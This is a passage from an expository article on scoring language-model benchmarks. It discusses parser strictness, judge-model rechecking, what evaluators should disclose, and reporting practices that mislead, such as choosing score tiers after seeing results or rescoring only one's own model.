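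The measured share of format errors also depends on the unit of counting. Huang and colleagues analyse failures on EverydayBench by component, and each task has about four. A file in the wrong format counts as a failure on all of them. The low-cost agents produced 33 invalid files, which were 7% of their runs but about 9% of their failed components, assuming the average number of components per task. Huang and colleagues prevent confusion by publishing the numbers of both runs and components.

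Evaluators most often leave out the check of passes. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026), a study of agents that turn questions into database queries, shows why the table should include it. The researchers scored answers against references they had reconstructed, then submitted two versions of their system for official grading. Their scorer had passed 19 answers that were officially wrong and failed none that were officially right.

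On the hard questions, this leniency added 5.7 points to one version's accuracy and 3.0 to the other's, which exaggerated the difference between them by 2.7 points. The researchers then used the error rate from one version to predict the bias for the other, and got 3.1 points, close to the 3.0 they measured. This is encouraging for evaluators who can check only a sample, but it is a single test, and other graders' error rates have varied widely between models.

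A comparison of several models needs one such table for each model and paired tests of the differences. It also helps to report how many questions the models differed on. On IndiaFinBench, all twelve models had the same result on 148 of the 406 questions, so every difference in the ranking came from the other 258.

### Papers that report more than one figure

*When History Helps and Hurts* (Sun, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) keeps the stages of grading separate. It tests whether models can use the right part of a conversation that contains pictures, video or sound. Fixed rules score each final answer. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviews only the answers that the rules rejected, with the model and test condition hidden. If its judgment is uncertain, the answer counts as wrong.

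The main results combine these two stages into one accuracy figure. Median accuracy on open-ended questions was 93.7% when models received the question and material directly, and 72.3% when they had to find part of that input earlier in the conversation. The rechecking is unlikely to have caused this drop. The judge could only raise scores, and it probably reviewed more answers in the conversation condition, where models failed more often, so excessive leniency would tend to understate the drop.

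Sun and colleagues also asked every question as multiple choice. Qwen3-Omni's overall accuracy was 77.3% in both the open-ended and multiple-choice versions. But on tasks that apply an earlier question to new material, it scored 81.8% on open-ended questions and 57.8% on multiple choice, where it also had to use answer options from earlier in the conversation. The overall average hides this difference, which is a good reason to report results by task type.

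It is also sensible to choose one main score and use a second to test the conclusions. *Evaluating Budgeted Context Projection with Unexecuted Companion Runs* (2026) compares agents that see their full context with agents that see a reduced version. Its main scorer accepts the first JSON object in a final answer, while a stricter one rejects answers with any prose around the JSON. Across 17 comparable tasks, the stricter scorer added one failure to each condition, so their order did not change.

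However, it also removed one of the 11 tasks that both agents had solved, and the study measures token savings only on those tasks. The reduced context used 25% fewer tokens under the main score and 29% fewer under the strict one. A reader who had seen only the failure counts would have assumed the choice of scorer made no difference. With so few tasks, one changed verdict can noticeably affect a result unrelated to format.

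### What to disclose

The table is hard to interpret without some information about how the evaluators produced it.

- **Exact prompt and output contract.** Readers need these to tell whether a model broke a stated rule or one that existed only in the scoring code.
- **Parser and fallback, with the code version.** Naming the software is not enough. According to Hasan and Lwowski, the toolkit VLMEvalKit picks a random option after its attempts at extraction fail, but returns a fixed value under another setting.
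- **Judge model and instructions.** Small changes in wording can change many verdicts, as Pall's rounding allowance did.
- **Who adjudicated, and what they knew.** A reader who knows which model wrote an answer, or which result would help the paper, may judge doubtful cases differently.
- **Which responses were eligible for rechecking.** Without the counts for each model, the reversal in Yang and Hou's comparison would look like a simple correction of scoring errors.
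- **When the rules were fixed.** Researchers who write a rule after seeing results may favour one model without meaning to.
- **Raw responses.** Other people can then apply a different parser or check the verdicts themselves.

Listing a scorer's known faults is also useful. *Inference for Reasoning Models* lists them for each of its scorers; for example, its strict mathematics scorer misses answers in other formats. The paper warns that reproducing a score exactly requires the scorer's implementation as well as the data and outputs. However, it does not distribute identifiers for its scorer code, so readers have the scoring rules but cannot confirm that they are running the same version.

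Tests of a parser should include wrong answers. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* checked 248 correct answers in various notations, and the scorer accepted 247. This is good evidence that the scorer can handle different notations, but the study notes that the check does not measure how often it accepts wrong answers.

A study can still be useful after a late rule change if the researchers disclose it. In the same study, the researchers extended the parser during the main run to read ratios and numbers with grouped digits. They kept the existing outputs and later rescored all 804 with the final parser. Every verdict matched the stored one, though they acknowledge that this check did not include rerunning the earliest parser.

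Yang and Hou started their recheck after seeing the first results. They also changed their planned panel of judges because one judge never finished, but they did so before looking at the totals. They disclose both facts and treat the rechecked accuracy as a test of how sensitive the comparison is to scoring. For Qwen's main run, they kept the parsed answers but not the complete responses, so nobody can apply another parser to those responses.

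Pall released all the models' predictions and the judge's verdict on each one, so readers who disagree with the strict-or-judge composite can calculate a different score.

### Practices that mislead

Choosing a tier after seeing the results can mislead readers. On IndiaFinBench, four of the twelve models came first or tied for first under one of the three rules, so if each developer published only the result that most favoured its model, all four could claim first place on the same responses. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the headline tier in advance. Those who did not can publish every tier they calculated.

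A developer that rescores only its own model's failures can create a lead where none exists. Suppose two models each give the same 1,000 responses as in the invented example. If one developer sends its model's failures to a semantic scorer and human readers but scores the rival strictly, it can report failure rates of 4.1% and 12.0% for identical responses. Sánchez and colleagues faced a similar imbalance because the contest teams' systems had built-in extraction and the frontier models did not. Parsing the frontier models' outputs made the comparison fairer.

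A developer can produce the same distortion by copying a rival's strict score from an older paper. Suppose the rival's model has a strict failure rate of 9.0% and an adjudicated rate of 3.0%, while the developer's model has an adjudicated rate of 4.1%. Beside the copied 9.0%, the developer's model appears to fail less than half as often as the rival's, although it fails more often when both are adjudicated. If the rival's responses are unavailable, the developer should compare strict scores or leave the cell blank.

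When researchers cannot avoid an uneven comparison, they should say which condition it favors. *HEPToolBench 1.2*, for example, warns that the 21 passes in its more strictly scored condition are a lower bound on the number a more tolerant scorer would find.

Dropping unreadable responses without saying so can lower a model's reported failure rate when more of its responses are unreadable. In the invented example, dropping them leaves only 20 failures. If those 20 answers had also broken the format, that rate would have fallen from 2.2% to zero, even though the model answered no more questions correctly.

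A score for only the readable or completed responses is still useful beside the full score. When Deveci and colleagues trained a small model on their benchmark, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by 5.4 points. The training also reduced the share of answers that ran out of tokens. On questions where neither the original nor the trained model ran out, the gain was only 1.9 points (95% interval −0.5 to 4.6), so much of the improvement came from finishing more answers.

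Calling a judge's verdict "true accuracy" hides the judge's mistakes. In the invented example, the semantic failure rate matches the best estimate only because the scorer rejected nine answers that people accepted and passed about nine wrong answers. These errors might not cancel out for another model. A label such as "accuracy as judged by phi4-mini" makes clear what was measured. Agreement between several judges does not justify a stronger label. Yang and Hou describe their panel's agreement as evidence that its verdicts are stable, and warn that judges with similar training can agree on a wrong answer.
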